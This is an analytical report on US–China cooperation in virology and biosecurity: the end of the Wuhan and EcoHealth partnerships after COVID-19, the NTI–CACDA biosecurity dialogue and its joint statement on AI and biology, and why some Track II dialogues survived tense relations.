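Unlike the EastWest Institute's spam team, the drafters also had a forum where they could present their guidelines. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had discussed codes of conduct for years, and a review conference, then planned for November 2021, gave the drafters a deadline.

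Each country had a university willing to write the guidelines. Tianjin University had already worked on the proposal for several years and put its name to it, and Johns Hopkins had experts who could make it acceptable to scientists elsewhere. The InterAcademy Partnership provided an editor who worked for neither country and an endorsement that did not depend on either government. The partners also had an existing text to revise, which is much easier to do online than starting a dialogue between strangers.

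Diplomatic support made the work safer for everyone involved. A Chinese academic takes a risk by editing a security document with Americans during a political crisis, but the risk is smaller if the foreign ministry wants the document. State Department support must have helped the Americans in the same way.

One project can't show which of these conditions was essential. But the forum, the authors and at least the Chinese diplomatic support were still in place in December 2022, when the guidelines failed to win endorsement. These conditions were enough for three institutions to finish a text, but endorsement required the consent of every government present, including several that were arguing about Ukraine.

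## Why did US–China cooperation in virology collapse after COVID-19?

Before 2020, American and Chinese virologists shared grants, trained together and visited each other's most secure laboratories. Much of this ended soon after the pandemic began, because many Americans suspected the main Chinese partner, the Wuhan Institute of Virology, of releasing the virus. The relationship was already weakening, as the US government had been withdrawing health experts from Beijing and prosecuting scientists who hid ties to China. The suspicion about Wuhan was particularly damaging because it extended to the Americans who knew the institute best and could have helped investigate it.

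### Laboratory partnerships before the pandemic

The Galveston National Laboratory, part of the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB), studies dangerous viruses at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the strictest level of containment. Its relationship with the Wuhan institute began in 2013, according to the laboratory's *The Galveston National Lab and Wuhan Institute of Virology* (2020). While the institute prepared to open China's first BSL-4 laboratory, the two institutions exchanged staff, and Galveston trained Chinese scientists, safety specialists and engineers.

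Science academies helped arrange this cooperation. From 2015 the National Academies held meetings on infectious diseases and laboratory safety with the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) and other institutions. The Americans, who included current and former BSL-4 directors and former military biodefence experts, met the directors of China's BSL-4 laboratories. Many participants ran such laboratories themselves, so they could change procedures when they got home.

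At one meeting in Harbin, which has a BSL-4 laboratory for animal diseases, the participants discussed norms for gene editing in research on pathogens. The leaders of the institutes that ran China's three BSL-4 laboratories also agreed to help create a network of such laboratories, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *U.S. China Dialogue on the Challenges of Emerging Infections, Laboratory Safety* (2019), a draft plan for the next meeting.

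James Le Duc and Yuan Zhiming, the laboratory directors in Galveston and Wuhan, argued for a worldwide network of labs in a *Science* editorial, *Network for safe and secure labs* (Le Duc and Yuan, 2018). They wrote that they had successfully transferred proven safety practices to Wuhan, but admitted that they had not solved how to fund joint research or how to exchange specimens. The problem of exchanging specimens became urgent in early 2020.

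Some outsiders doubted that training would be enough. Before the Wuhan laboratory opened, the safety consultant Tim Trevan told Scientific American that such laboratories need staff who feel free to speak up, and that this might be difficult in a hierarchical society. Yuan replied that he told his staff to report what they had or hadn't done, and that transparency was "the basis of the lab".

By then China was also training other countries in biosafety. From 2017 the Wuhan institute ran a yearly workshop for developing countries, hosted by China's foreign ministry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. More than 600 people from about 40 countries had enrolled, according to an entry in a Biological Weapons Convention database.

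### The EcoHealth grant

American money reached Wuhan mainly through EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit in New York that studied how animal diseases spread to people. In May 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, gave EcoHealth a five-year grant to study the risk from bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed part of it to the Wuhan institute.

The sums were small, totaling $1,413,720 over about five years, or less than $300,000 a year. GAO's *Federal Research* (2023), a study by Congress's audit office, traced $598,611 from the NIH grant to the institute. The other $815,109 came from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), through the University of California, Davis, and then EcoHealth.

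NIH did not supervise the Wuhan institute itself. Under American grant rules, EcoHealth had to do that, and at first this seemed to work. EcoHealth's staff met their Wuhan colleagues in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019 and went to Wuhan at least once a year, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). (HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services, to which NIH belongs.)

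EcoHealth's progress report for the year to May 2019 was due that September, but EcoHealth did not submit it until August 2021, and for almost two years NIH did not ask for it. When NIH's experts read the report, they thought a virus produced in one Wuhan experiment had grown fast enough that EcoHealth had been required to tell NIH immediately. EcoHealth answered that it had already reported the same experiment a year earlier. The inspector general did not judge the science, but recorded that NIH did not believe the work described in either report was connected with COVID-19.

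### Americans leave Beijing

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had worked in China for 30 years. Its staff there fell from about 47 when Donald Trump took office in January 2017 to about 14 by March 2020, according to Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*. American posts fell from eight to three. Chinese employees held most of the lost jobs, and many of them were medical experts who had stayed longer than the Americans and knew the system better.

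Other agencies left too. The National Science Foundation closed its Beijing office in 2018, along with all its other foreign offices. USAID closed its Beijing office in 2019, partly because it had less access to Chinese officials and partly because it objected to China's model of development. A US official told Reuters that the White House saw the relationship as one-sided and had pressed agencies to stop funding programmes in China.

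Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist, held one of the lost posts. She worked inside China CDC, training the people China sent to investigate outbreaks. She left in July 2019 after learning that her post would end that September, according to Reuters' *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*. The US CDC said the Chinese programme had become capable enough that it no longer needed a resident adviser. A former adviser said American health officials had argued for years about whether China should pay for its own training.

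These cuts came before anyone had heard of COVID-19, so the dispute about its origin can't explain them.

### The first months of 2020

As the virus spread from Wuhan, Le Duc (2020) wrote that American and Chinese scientists still had "open and positive" relations. There was some evidence for this, since in early January Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, had told his American counterpart, Robert Redfield, that the disease looked like a new coronavirus.

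The US government offered on 6 January to send a CDC team to China, but in mid-February it was still waiting for permission. The World Health Organization (WHO) then negotiated a visit from 16 to 24 February that included two American experts.

Galveston's scientists could not get the virus from their partner in Wuhan either. They repeatedly asked for a sample to begin their research, but the request stalled because the Chinese government apparently had to approve it. The South China Morning Post's *Wuhan lab and web of Chinese red tape that delayed US scientists* describes emails in which Le Duc warned his colleagues that delay could damage China's standing. The partnership gave him contacts in Wuhan, but they probably lacked the authority to share the virus.

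### How Washington cut off the money

| Date | American action |
|---|---|
| 19 April 2020 | NIH tells EcoHealth to stop paying the Wuhan institute |
| 24 April 2020 | NIH terminates the whole grant |
| 8 July 2020 | NIH restores the grant but suspends all work under it |
| 25 May 2021 | The Senate approves an amendment barring federal funds for the institute |
| 19 August 2022 | NIH ends the institute's part of the grant |
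| July–September 2023 | HHS suspends the institute, then bars it from federal funds for ten years |
| January 2025 | HHS bars EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years |
| May 2025 | Trump orders an end to funding for certain risky research abroad |

In April 2020, NIH terminated EcoHealth's grant "for convenience" while it was still reviewing allegations that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had released the virus. The inspector general later found that this was not a valid reason under federal rules. The termination notice also failed to tell EcoHealth how to appeal. EcoHealth appealed anyway, and NIH reversed the termination.

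The new conditions were almost impossible for EcoHealth to meet. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) records that NIH told EcoHealth to arrange for outsiders to inspect the Wuhan laboratories and their records, and to ask whether staff had possessed the COVID-19 virus before December 2019. As a private American nonprofit, EcoHealth could not order a Chinese state laboratory to comply, and it had even less influence after it stopped paying the laboratory.

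In November 2021 NIH asked EcoHealth for the institute's original laboratory notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth said it had no copies and forwarded the request to the institute. NIH asked again in January 2022, and EcoHealth forwarded that letter too. NIH never received the records, and in August it ended the institute's part of the grant.

HHS barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from federal funding for ten years, although the standard period is three. One reason was that HHS's emails to addresses on the institute's English website had bounced, according to the Washington Examiner's *HHS pulls all federal funding from Wuhan Institute of Virology*. The ban had little immediate financial effect because NIH had sent the institute no money since July 2020, according to Reuters' *US suspends federal funding to Wuhan lab over non-compliance*.

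HHS then debarred EcoHealth for five years. Its *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) justifies the ban as protecting the government's "business interests", which is the language of grant management. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak After COVID Select Reveals* (2025) is much more accusatory, saying that EcoHealth and Daszak facilitated gain-of-function research in Wuhan. The term usually means research that makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. NIH had decided in 2016 that EcoHealth's grant was not covered by the federal pause on funding such work.

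In May 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directing agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had already lost its US funding, but the order also affects Chinese laboratories that no one has accused of wrongdoing.

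### The dispute over raw data

WHO sent a larger international team to Wuhan in January 2021. In a joint report published that March, the team and its Chinese counterparts called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The day it came out, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that they had not assessed that possibility thoroughly enough and that the international team had struggled to get raw data.

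The raw data included records on individual early patients. A summary might give the number who had visited a market, but an investigator could use the records to check who had questioned the patients, when they fell ill and whether earlier cases had been missed. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, said the visitors could look at data in Wuhan, but that Chinese law prevented them from copying or taking away some of it.

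In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase of its study of the virus's origins, which would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China refused. By then Beijing would have seen an audit as a search for evidence against it, and its refusal made Washington suspect that there was something to find.

### China's own measures

China had begun to tighten control before the pandemic. Rules issued in 2019 require official approval before foreign partners can use Chinese human genetic material and related data. In April 2020 CNN reported that notices on the websites of two Chinese universities required central government approval for papers on the virus's origin. China passed its Biosecurity Law that October.

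Many governments regulate the export of pathogens and patient data, as some of these rules do. Requiring central approval for research on one politically awkward question is different because it lets officials decide which findings other scientists can see.

Zha Daojiong of Peking University writes in the South China Morning Post that Chinese scientists and their regulators feared the space for normal work on biosafety was narrowing both at home and abroad. They were finding it harder to get knowledge, materials and equipment with both civilian and military uses. In May 2020, Yuan had told a state broadcaster that his laboratory still wanted to expand its international cooperation (CGTN, *China has maintained close cooperation with U.S. in virology research*, 2020).

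Beijing made accusations of its own. *Coronavirus Research in China* (Clarke and Lam, 2021) reports that the foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying rejected the American allegations and said the United States should open up its own biological laboratory. She meant the one at Fort Detrick, an army base in Maryland.

The Chinese government set out its full case in April 2025 in a white paper, *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing: China's Actions and Stance*. It says China informed WHO promptly, shared the virus's genetic sequence and received international experts. It cites the 2021 joint report's conclusion on a laboratory accident, accuses the United States of politicising the question, and suggests that the virus may have been circulating in the United States earlier than officials reported. It calls for the next stage of the search to take place there. China did share the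 sequence early, in January 2020, and did receive the experts. But the white paper does not settle the complaint about raw data, because a team can visit without being allowed to check the records.

### Where the question of the virus's origin stands

Nobody has established how the pandemic began. The main possibilities are that the virus passed to people from an animal, perhaps at a market, or that it infected someone during research, in a lab or in the field.

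WHO's Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence pointed to animals as the source of the virus, either directly from bats or through another species. It could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the information it needed. The missing material included hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on animals sold at Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. The group was not unanimous; one member resigned and three others asked for their names to be removed.

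American intelligence agencies have disagreed too. In January 2025 the CIA said it now thought a research-related origin more likely, but with low confidence.

### What publication counts show

In the first months of the pandemic, papers with both American and Chinese authors made up 4.9 percent of the world's coronavirus papers, up from 3.6 percent before the pandemic, according to *Consolidation in a crisis* (Fry, Cai and colleagues, 2020). Scientists who already knew each other could write up results quickly by email, even while their governments argued.

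This is weak evidence of what happened later. Papers also lag behind the collaboration that produced them. An article from 2021 may report samples that a team collected in 2018, so the number of joint papers may stay high for a year or two after new joint work has stopped.

The pandemic also overlapped with the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department started in November 2018 to pursue theft of trade secrets and other economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics were about undisclosed jobs in China or money from China. NIH was making similar inquiries. The GAO describes a biomedical researcher, convicted by May 2020, who had not told the government that he also worked at two Chinese universities. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022, after several cases had failed and critics had accused it of racial profiling.

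Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, tried to isolate the effect of the NIH investigations by comparing American life scientists who had coauthors in China to those who had coauthors in other foreign countries. After the investigations began in 2018, the first group became less productive than the second, especially when the comparison accounted for their papers' influence. The pandemic can't easily explain the whole difference, because it disrupted foreign collaboration for both groups. But the study measures scientists' overall output, not the number of joint virology papers.

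The two causes are easier to separate in the documents on the Wuhan institute. NIH cut off the institute over biosafety and missing records, not undisclosed jobs, and HHS barred it more than a year after the China Initiative had ended. The origins dispute ended these particular partnerships, though the initiative probably made many American scientists more cautious about China.

### How suspicion ended expert contact

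#### The experts were also suspects

Le Duc knew more than almost any other American about safety at the Wuhan laboratory, so congressional staff asked him about it. In April 2020, before briefing them, he sent a draft to Shi Zhengli, the institute's leading coronavirus researcher, and invited her to make any changes she liked. *U.S. virologist let Wuhan scientists revise his Congressional briefing*, by the American campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes the exchange using emails the group obtained under public records laws. UTMB says that Le Duc only wanted her to check his description of her research and that nothing came of it. The emails suggest she did return a reviewed document, but they don't show what, if anything, she changed.

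Scientists normally check facts with colleagues, but Shi's laboratory was the subject of the inquiry, so her answers could not be treated as independent. An internal State Department memo from that spring mentions a broader suspicion that foreign virologists who had worked with Shi "might be doing her a favor".

Daszak had a similar problem. He was the only US-based member of WHO's 2021 team, and he had funded the Wuhan institute the team was visiting. He knew the place and the people, but few of those who already suspected the institute would trust his conclusions. An investigator without such ties would have been more credible but would have needed much longer to learn what to ask.

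#### Contact became a legal and career risk

On 24 April 2020, the day NIH terminated the EcoHealth grant, the Department of Education opened an investigation of the University of Texas. The department's *Notice of Investigation and Record Requests* (2020) quotes the editorial by Le Duc and Yuan as evidence of the university's ties to Wuhan. The department demanded the names and contact details of everyone who had worked with the laboratory there. It also asked for records about the head of Zoom, without explaining why.

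UTMB's interim president, Ben Raimer, told staff that the university had met its reporting duties and received no money from foreign scientific partners (Raimer (2020), in *Information regarding a U.S. Department of Education Request*). In 2022, U.S. Right to Know published UTMB's agreement with the Wuhan institute, which let either side ask the other to destroy "secret files". UTMB had put the same clause in its agreements with laboratories in Harbin and Kunming, though the Kunming laboratory had apparently not signed.

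UTMB called the clause poorly drafted, took responsibility for it and terminated the agreements. It said no one had ever asked Galveston to destroy records, none had been destroyed, and the laboratories had never done joint research on coronaviruses. The clause may have been careless boilerplate, but after the pandemic it looked sinister. Rep. Roy's office (2022) wrote to Le Duc himself with questions about it.

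The Department of Education also demanded records from the University of Alabama about an alleged partnership with the Wuhan institute, Tuscaloosa Thread reported. The pressure later spread beyond virology. In January 2025 the University of Michigan ended a two-decade partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University after a congressman objected, according to the Department of Education, which then opened an investigation. The department's letter named and criticised a Michigan professor who had said that people exaggerated the threat of Chinese technology theft, Bridge Michigan reported. In May 2026 the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Cassidy, Walberg, and Banks Sound Alarm on Chinese Communist Party* (2026) announced letters to several more universities.

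A young American virologist choosing a project would notice all this. Collaboration with China can decline even without a ban if researchers can work with partners in Singapore or Germany without risking an investigation.

#### Data became evidence

Laboratory notebooks were useful mainly to other scientists before 2020, but after NIH began looking for violations, their contents could cause the institute to lose its funding and embarrass the Chinese government.

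Handing over the notebooks would have been risky for the institute even if they showed nothing wrong, because a hostile reader could ask why a page was missing or make an ordinary mistake look suspicious. If they did show something wrong, the institute would have had even more reason to withhold them. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of what they contain, though it understandably made Americans more suspicious. It also gave Washington another reason to cut ties, which left the institute with even less to gain from handing them over.

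### Had closer ties brought any transparency?

Critics of the partnerships can argue that the United States lost nothing by ending them. EcoHealth's staff had met their Wuhan partners at least 20 times, and its contracts gave it the right to examine their records, but it couldn't get the notebooks. Galveston had helped train Wuhan's staff but couldn't get a sample of the virus.

This argument is strong for the period after an accusation but weaker for ordinary times. The inspector general found that the institute had cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years and stopped only after the outbreak. Americans also learned at the academies' meetings about facilities that few outsiders knew of. At one meeting, a professor from Kunming described a new high-security primate laboratory there that was missing from a 2017 WHO list of such laboratories, according to U.S. Right to Know.

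The resident adviser in Beijing is the hardest case to judge. Bao-Ping Zhu, who once held the post, told Reuters that someone in Quick's position could have helped governments move much faster. Another former CDC epidemiologist, Scott McNabb, thought an adviser would probably have made little difference, because Chinese officials were suppressing information. McNabb may be right about the government's decisions, but an adviser there in December 2019 might well have heard about the Wuhan cases before the US CDC did, on 31 December. An earlier adviser, Robert Fontaine, had won a Chinese honour partly for helping to investigate clusters of unexplained pneumonia.

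Some contact continued even after NIH suspended the grant in July 2020, through two projects that did not require anyone to hand over records from Wuhan. The academies held their dialogue online on 13 and 14 October 2020 to discuss vaccines and coronaviruses in pigs, and CAS invited two extra China CDC experts to the second session, according to emails published by U.S. Right to Know (2022). Experts in Tianjin and Baltimore finished their biosecurity guidelines in 2021.

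## How did unofficial biosecurity talks resume?

The Washington nonprofit NTI and the Beijing arms-control association CACDA began an unofficial dialogue on biosecurity by video in April 2024. They met in Beijing in November 2025 and issued a joint statement dated February 2026. A separate dialogue on healthcare had continued online through the pandemic, so contact on biology had never stopped completely. But the new talks dealt directly with security, and the joint statement focused on the misuse of biology by terrorists and other non-state actors.

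### From video calls to Beijing

More than 20 experts from universities, companies and non-governmental organisations attended the first meeting, on 2 April 2024. NTI reports that they defined key terms, compared ways of governing dual-use research and looked for areas where they could cooperate. Starting with definitions was sensible, given the translation problem the Tianjin drafters had faced.

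The second meeting, on 14 and 15 January 2025, had a more practical agenda. According to NTI (2025), participants discussed oversight of dual-use research, screening of DNA orders, safeguards for AI in the life sciences, and training for younger specialists. All four subjects reappear in the joint statement, so participants were probably already discussing much of its content ten months before the Beijing meeting.

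The two organisations had already worked together. According to NTI's *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving*, they and a Chinese state centre for nuclear security run a Track II dialogue on protecting nuclear material, which has met several times since 2018. The biosecurity talks also had the same two chairs throughout, Jaime Yassif of NTI and Dai Huaicheng of CACDA, who both signed the statement. NTI will presumably need a new chair for the talks, because its news release describes Yassif as its "then-vice president".

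NTI says the biosecurity series will continue, but there is no public record of another round since November 2025. The first three meetings were nine or ten months apart, so the next is a little overdue. Travel doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since the nuclear security group met in Beijing in July 2026, and in November NTI reported that another of its delegations had been there to discuss preventing accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

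### The seven recommendations

NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) warns that malicious actors could exploit advances in biology and AI. It singles out the danger of mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Scientists worry that immune systems might not recognise these organisms.

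The statement addresses all seven recommendations to "the international community", which could mean almost anyone, so the table's last column is an interpretation of who would have to carry them out.

| | What the statement asks for | Who would mainly have to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make preventing non-state misuse a shared priority | Governments |
| 2 | Join international efforts to assess new biological risks, including those involving AI | Governments and scientists |
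| 3 | Invest in technical guardrails for AI used in biology | Governments and private funders, with AI developers |
| 4 | Pursue mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders and of customers | Governments to make the rules, companies to follow them |
| 5 | Help experts write joint standards for overseeing dual-use research | Experts, with governments using the result |
| 6 | Develop national and international frameworks against mirror life | Governments, with help from independent experts |
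| 7 | Train the next generation of biosecurity leaders | Funders, universities and institutes |

The sixth item, on mirror organisms, contains the firmest language, a "shared view that such organisms should never be created". It is also easy to agree to, because nobody has made a mirror organism and neither country would have to close a laboratory. The fifth and seventh items are partly requests for more support for the kind of people who attended the meeting. The statement includes no deadlines or budgets.

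Mandatory screening is the most demanding request, and it goes well beyond the Tianjin guidelines. The Chinese DNA companies in Weiwen Zhang's survey worried about the cost, but a legal requirement would mean that companies that screen are no longer at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. NTI and CACDA add that the requirements should fit each country's "domestic laws and practices", which makes the idea easier to accept but also allows the two countries to set different standards. A buyer with bad intentions could then order from the country with weaker standards.

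In June 2026, leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft AI joined biotechnology executives and former security officials in a letter asking Congress for mandatory safeguards on synthetic DNA and RNA, according to HLTH's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic Call for Synthetic DNA Screening Regulations* (2026). NTI and CACDA had made a similar request four months earlier, but there is no sign that the letter came from their talks. Biosecurity specialists had been promoting screening for years, so if Congress passes such a law, it will be hard to give the dialogue much credit.

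### What the statement asks of AI tools

The joint statement calls for guardrails to prevent misuse of "AIxBio" capabilities (AI applied to biology). It does not specify any type of model or whether developers should test a model before releasing it.

NTI has been more specific on its own. NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* describes three dangers: AI could make it easier for malicious people to cause harm with biology, increase the harm they can do, and weaken defenses against them. The paper recommends that governments and private funders pay for guardrails, and that life science funders reward responsible development. NTI has also proposed "managed access", in which developers let only validated users use the biological models that add to these risks. CACDA did not agree to any of this, though the third recommendation is broad enough to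 include it.

The guardrails and the screening of DNA orders depend on each other. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that someone must physically make and test an AI-generated design before it has any practical use. Companies that make DNA to order are therefore well placed to catch dangerous designs. But the briefing also cites a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that AI might design harmful sequences that current screening tools can't detect. A law that required every company to screen with outdated software could miss the most worrying orders, so regulators would need to update the standard as the models improve.

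### Why begin with non-state actors?

The emphasis on non-state actors seems to have come late. NTI's account of the April 2024 meeting refers to "accidental or deliberate misuse", and its account of the January 2025 meeting refers to deliberate misuse and "catastrophic accidents". Neither mentions non-state actors. The joint statement mentions them in its opening paragraph and first recommendation, but never uses the word "accident".

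No published account explains the change. The most likely reason is that neither government has to defend terrorists. The more successful cyber exercise of 2011 had a similar advantage. Chinese officials also knew the subject from their 2016 draft code for biologists.

Neither the statement nor NTI's accounts of the three meetings mention the origin of COVID-19 or suspicions that either state has a weapons programme. Participants may have raised these subjects privately. If so, the organisers kept them out of print, which probably made a joint text possible. The omission also means the text deals mainly with one of the ways people could start an epidemic. A state laboratory that worked carelessly or secretly made weapons could still support all seven recommendations.

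### How the healthcare dialogue compares

Another unofficial group, a Track II dialogue on healthcare, did address the virus's origin in writing. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and Peking University's National School of Development have run the dialogue since 2017. According to the National Committee, participants met over Zoom in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and in person again in North Carolina in 2023.

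Gao Fu, then head of China CDC, took part in the July 2021 round, the same month that WHO proposed auditing laboratories in Wuhan. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare Consensus Agreement* (2021) has a paragraph on the dispute over COVID-19's origins. The participants called the search for the origins a complex scientific issue that politics had made harder, then turned to sharing good practice in laboratory safety. They wanted more transparency about work on dangerous pathogens, but did not ask China for the missing data or endorse an audit.

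In June 2024 the dialogue held a session in Tianjin, its first in China since 2019. Peking University's *US-China Track II Dialogue Successfully Held in Tianjin* (2024) reports that 21 experts attended. Gao was among them again, and the others included a former Chinese vice-minister of health, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, and people from drug companies such as Merck and CanSino.

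The consensus agreement from Tianjin calls health cooperation between the two countries "imperative", but mostly recommends small projects with limited security risks. For example, the countries could share aggregate figures on avian flu or maternal deaths. If that is too sensitive, researchers in each country could run the same analysis on their own data and exchange only the results. The participants also suggested joint work on lasting threats such as tuberculosis, HIV and polio. They wanted manufacturing and security experts from both countries to explore how to separate risky techniques from the ordinary production of medicines.

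Unlike NTI and CACDA, they also named laws they thought were doing damage. They wrote that China's Biosecurity Law and the BIOSECURE Act, American legislation aimed at certain Chinese biotechnology companies, made it risky for organisations from the two countries to develop drugs and vaccines together. They may be right, but several participants worked for companies that benefit from this trade and so had a reason to dislike restrictions.

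The group has since moved closer to NTI's subject. Its consensus agreement from July 2025 recommends that the United States coordinate with China on AI and biosecurity oversight, with shared guardrails against misuse. In June 2026, participants meeting in Hangzhou found that conditions for cooperation had worsened again. Their agreement accepts that dual-use biotechnology and identifiable health data raise real security concerns, but criticizes a broader "over-securitization", citing visa denials, the end of foreign subawards under NIH grants, and a fall in joint academic papers from a peak of roughly 15,000 in 2020. The participants also acknowledged that transparency can build trust but can be a vulnerability when politicians treat biomedical research as a security matter. The Wuhan institute's notebooks were an earlier example of this vulnerability.

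### Have the governments responded?

Neither government appears to have replied publicly to the NTI–CACDA statement. The healthcare group regularly sends its agreements to both governments, but that shows only that officials received them.

Two later meetings give little sign that biosecurity has moved up the official agenda. *China, US hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) reports that participants in the August 2026 dialogue, co-hosted by the Communist Party's International Department, called for cooperation in areas including healthcare, AI and food security, but the published list does not include biosecurity. That September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold an official AI dialogue. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI, but did not mention biology. Officials could still discuss biological misuse there, since it is one of the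 better-known risks of AI.

### Can the talks answer critics who see China as the threat?

Some American critics think the main biological danger from China is the Chinese state. They suspect it of hiding a laboratory accident in Wuhan, and some suspect it of keeping a weapons programme. To them, a joint statement about terrorists leaves out the most important problem.

The dialogue can't settle whether China has a secret biological weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that China joined the treaty in 1984 and has consistently supported the complete prohibition and destruction of biological weapons. But a CACDA expert could sincerely repeat this position without knowing whether a secret programme exists.

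Even good access to laboratories might not reveal a state's intentions. In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published as the presidents met in September 2026, Nathan Paxton argues that intentions are hard to read because the same biological tools serve peaceful and hostile purposes. The decision to seek a weapon is also made outside the laboratory, and depends on what a government wants and whom it fears. Paxton adds that suspicion in one area spreads to others. If Washington tries to shut China out of advanced AI, Beijing may also become more suspicious of American intentions in biology. The Chinese government also has complaints about American laboratories, so a dialogue about state programmes would have to cover those of both countries.

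Experts can answer narrower questions, such as how a Chinese university reviews a risky experiment, whether DNA companies check domestic orders, and who enforces the rules. They could also discuss what evidence would reassure each side about a government laboratory, though there is no public sign that NTI and CACDA have tried this.

Most American voters seem willing to let such talks go ahead. In a YouGov poll that NTI commissioned with ReThink Media, nearly 80 percent of registered voters thought that working with China against catastrophic threats, including bioterrorism, served American security. But voters who hold that view may still oppose cooperation with Chinese state laboratories.

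Some of the recommendations would make sense even if the critics were right about China. An American law on DNA screening would make it harder for terrorists to buy dangerous sequences, although it wouldn't stop a government that can make DNA in its own laboratories. The critics have a better case against joint training and joint risk assessments, in which American specialists might reveal where their defences are weak.

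## Why did some dialogues survive bad relations while others ended?

A dialogue needs funding and the tolerance of both governments. In the few cases where the reasons for an ending are on record, the dialogue had lost its funding, government tolerance, or both. The subject mattered less than one might expect. A dialogue that covers Taiwan and military relations was still meeting in October 2025, while the last publicly recorded CSIS–CICIR cyber round was in 2017.

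### Ten dialogues and six shocks

The table compares ten dialogues across six shocks to US–China relations. The first column covers the year after the American indictments of May 2014. The others cover the trade war in 2018 and 2019, the pandemic from 2020 to mid-2022, the six months after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, the rest of 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that February, and the tariffs of 2025. "Unknown" means there is no public record either way.

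| Dialogue | 2014 indictments | Trade war | Pandemic | Pelosi visit | Balloon | 2025 tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS–CICIR, cybersecurity | Paused until February 2015 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Belfer–CIISS, cybersecurity | Unknown | Met, April 2019 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| EastWest Institute, cybersecurity | Unknown | Met, June 2018 | Ended, institute closed | Ended | Ended | Ended |
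| Carnegie–SIIS, nuclear command | Not begun | Met until November 2019 | Ended, paper finished | Ended | Ended | Ended |
| Nuclear Track 1.5 | Met, June 2014 | Missed 2018 Beijing round, met May 2019, then suspended | Suspended, one online review | Suspended | Suspended | Unknown |
| National Committee, strategic security | Paused | Paused | Resumed online, May 2021 | No round | Online, October 2023 | Met, October |
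| National Committee, digital economy | Not begun | Began, met twice in 2019 | Online | Online, December 2022 | Online in February, in person in December | Met, October |
| National Committee–Peking University, healthcare | Not begun | Met, 2019 | Online | Online in 2022, month unclear | Met, 2023 | Met |
| Tianjin–Johns Hopkins, biosecurity | Unknown | Met, July 2019 | Online, 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
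| NTI–CACDA, nuclear security | Not begun | Began, 2018 | Not in person | Not in person | Not in person | Unknown |

The NTI–CACDA biosecurity talks are missing because they began only in 2024. They have been through one of these shocks, the tariffs, and the two sides met in Beijing that November.

No public evidence shows that Pelosi's visit or the balloon ended any of these dialogues, partly because several had already stopped. The 2025 tariffs did little visible damage either. CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua University, met the Carnegie Endowment online on 3 April, the day after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world (CISS, 2025). It hosted a Carnegie delegation at the university in October. According to CUSEF's *The 2nd China-U.S. Strategic Security and Stability Dialogue Held* (2025), a former US deputy secretary of state and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff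 attended another dialogue in Zhejiang province on 24 and 25 April. At the time, each country's tariffs on the other exceeded 100 percent.

### Official tolerance

The most useful comparison is between two dialogues that the 2014 indictments affected differently. China responded by shutting down the official cyber working group, and by late June the State Department was publicly asking to restart it, according to PBS's *U.S. seeks resumption of cyber talks with China* (2014). The CSIS–CICIR talks were already idle and did not resume until 2015.

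But on 8 June, 20 days after the indictments, PLA officers met Americans in Hawaii for the nuclear dialogue. *U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue, Phase VIII Report* (Glosny, Twomey and Jacobs, 2014) describes the Chinese delegation of 13 as the largest in the annual series and more senior than usual. The Americans had expected a confrontation, but one Chinese participant told them, "We don't oppose continued U.S. presence; we don't challenge primacy." Glosny and his co-writers helped to run the meeting, so they may have described its mood too favorably, but they had no reason to misreport who attended.

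Beijing evidently chose which dialogues to suspend. Closing the forum on hacking made clear what it was protesting. Cancelling the nuclear talks would have deprived the PLA of a chance to question Americans about missile defence, and few people outside the two governments would have noticed.

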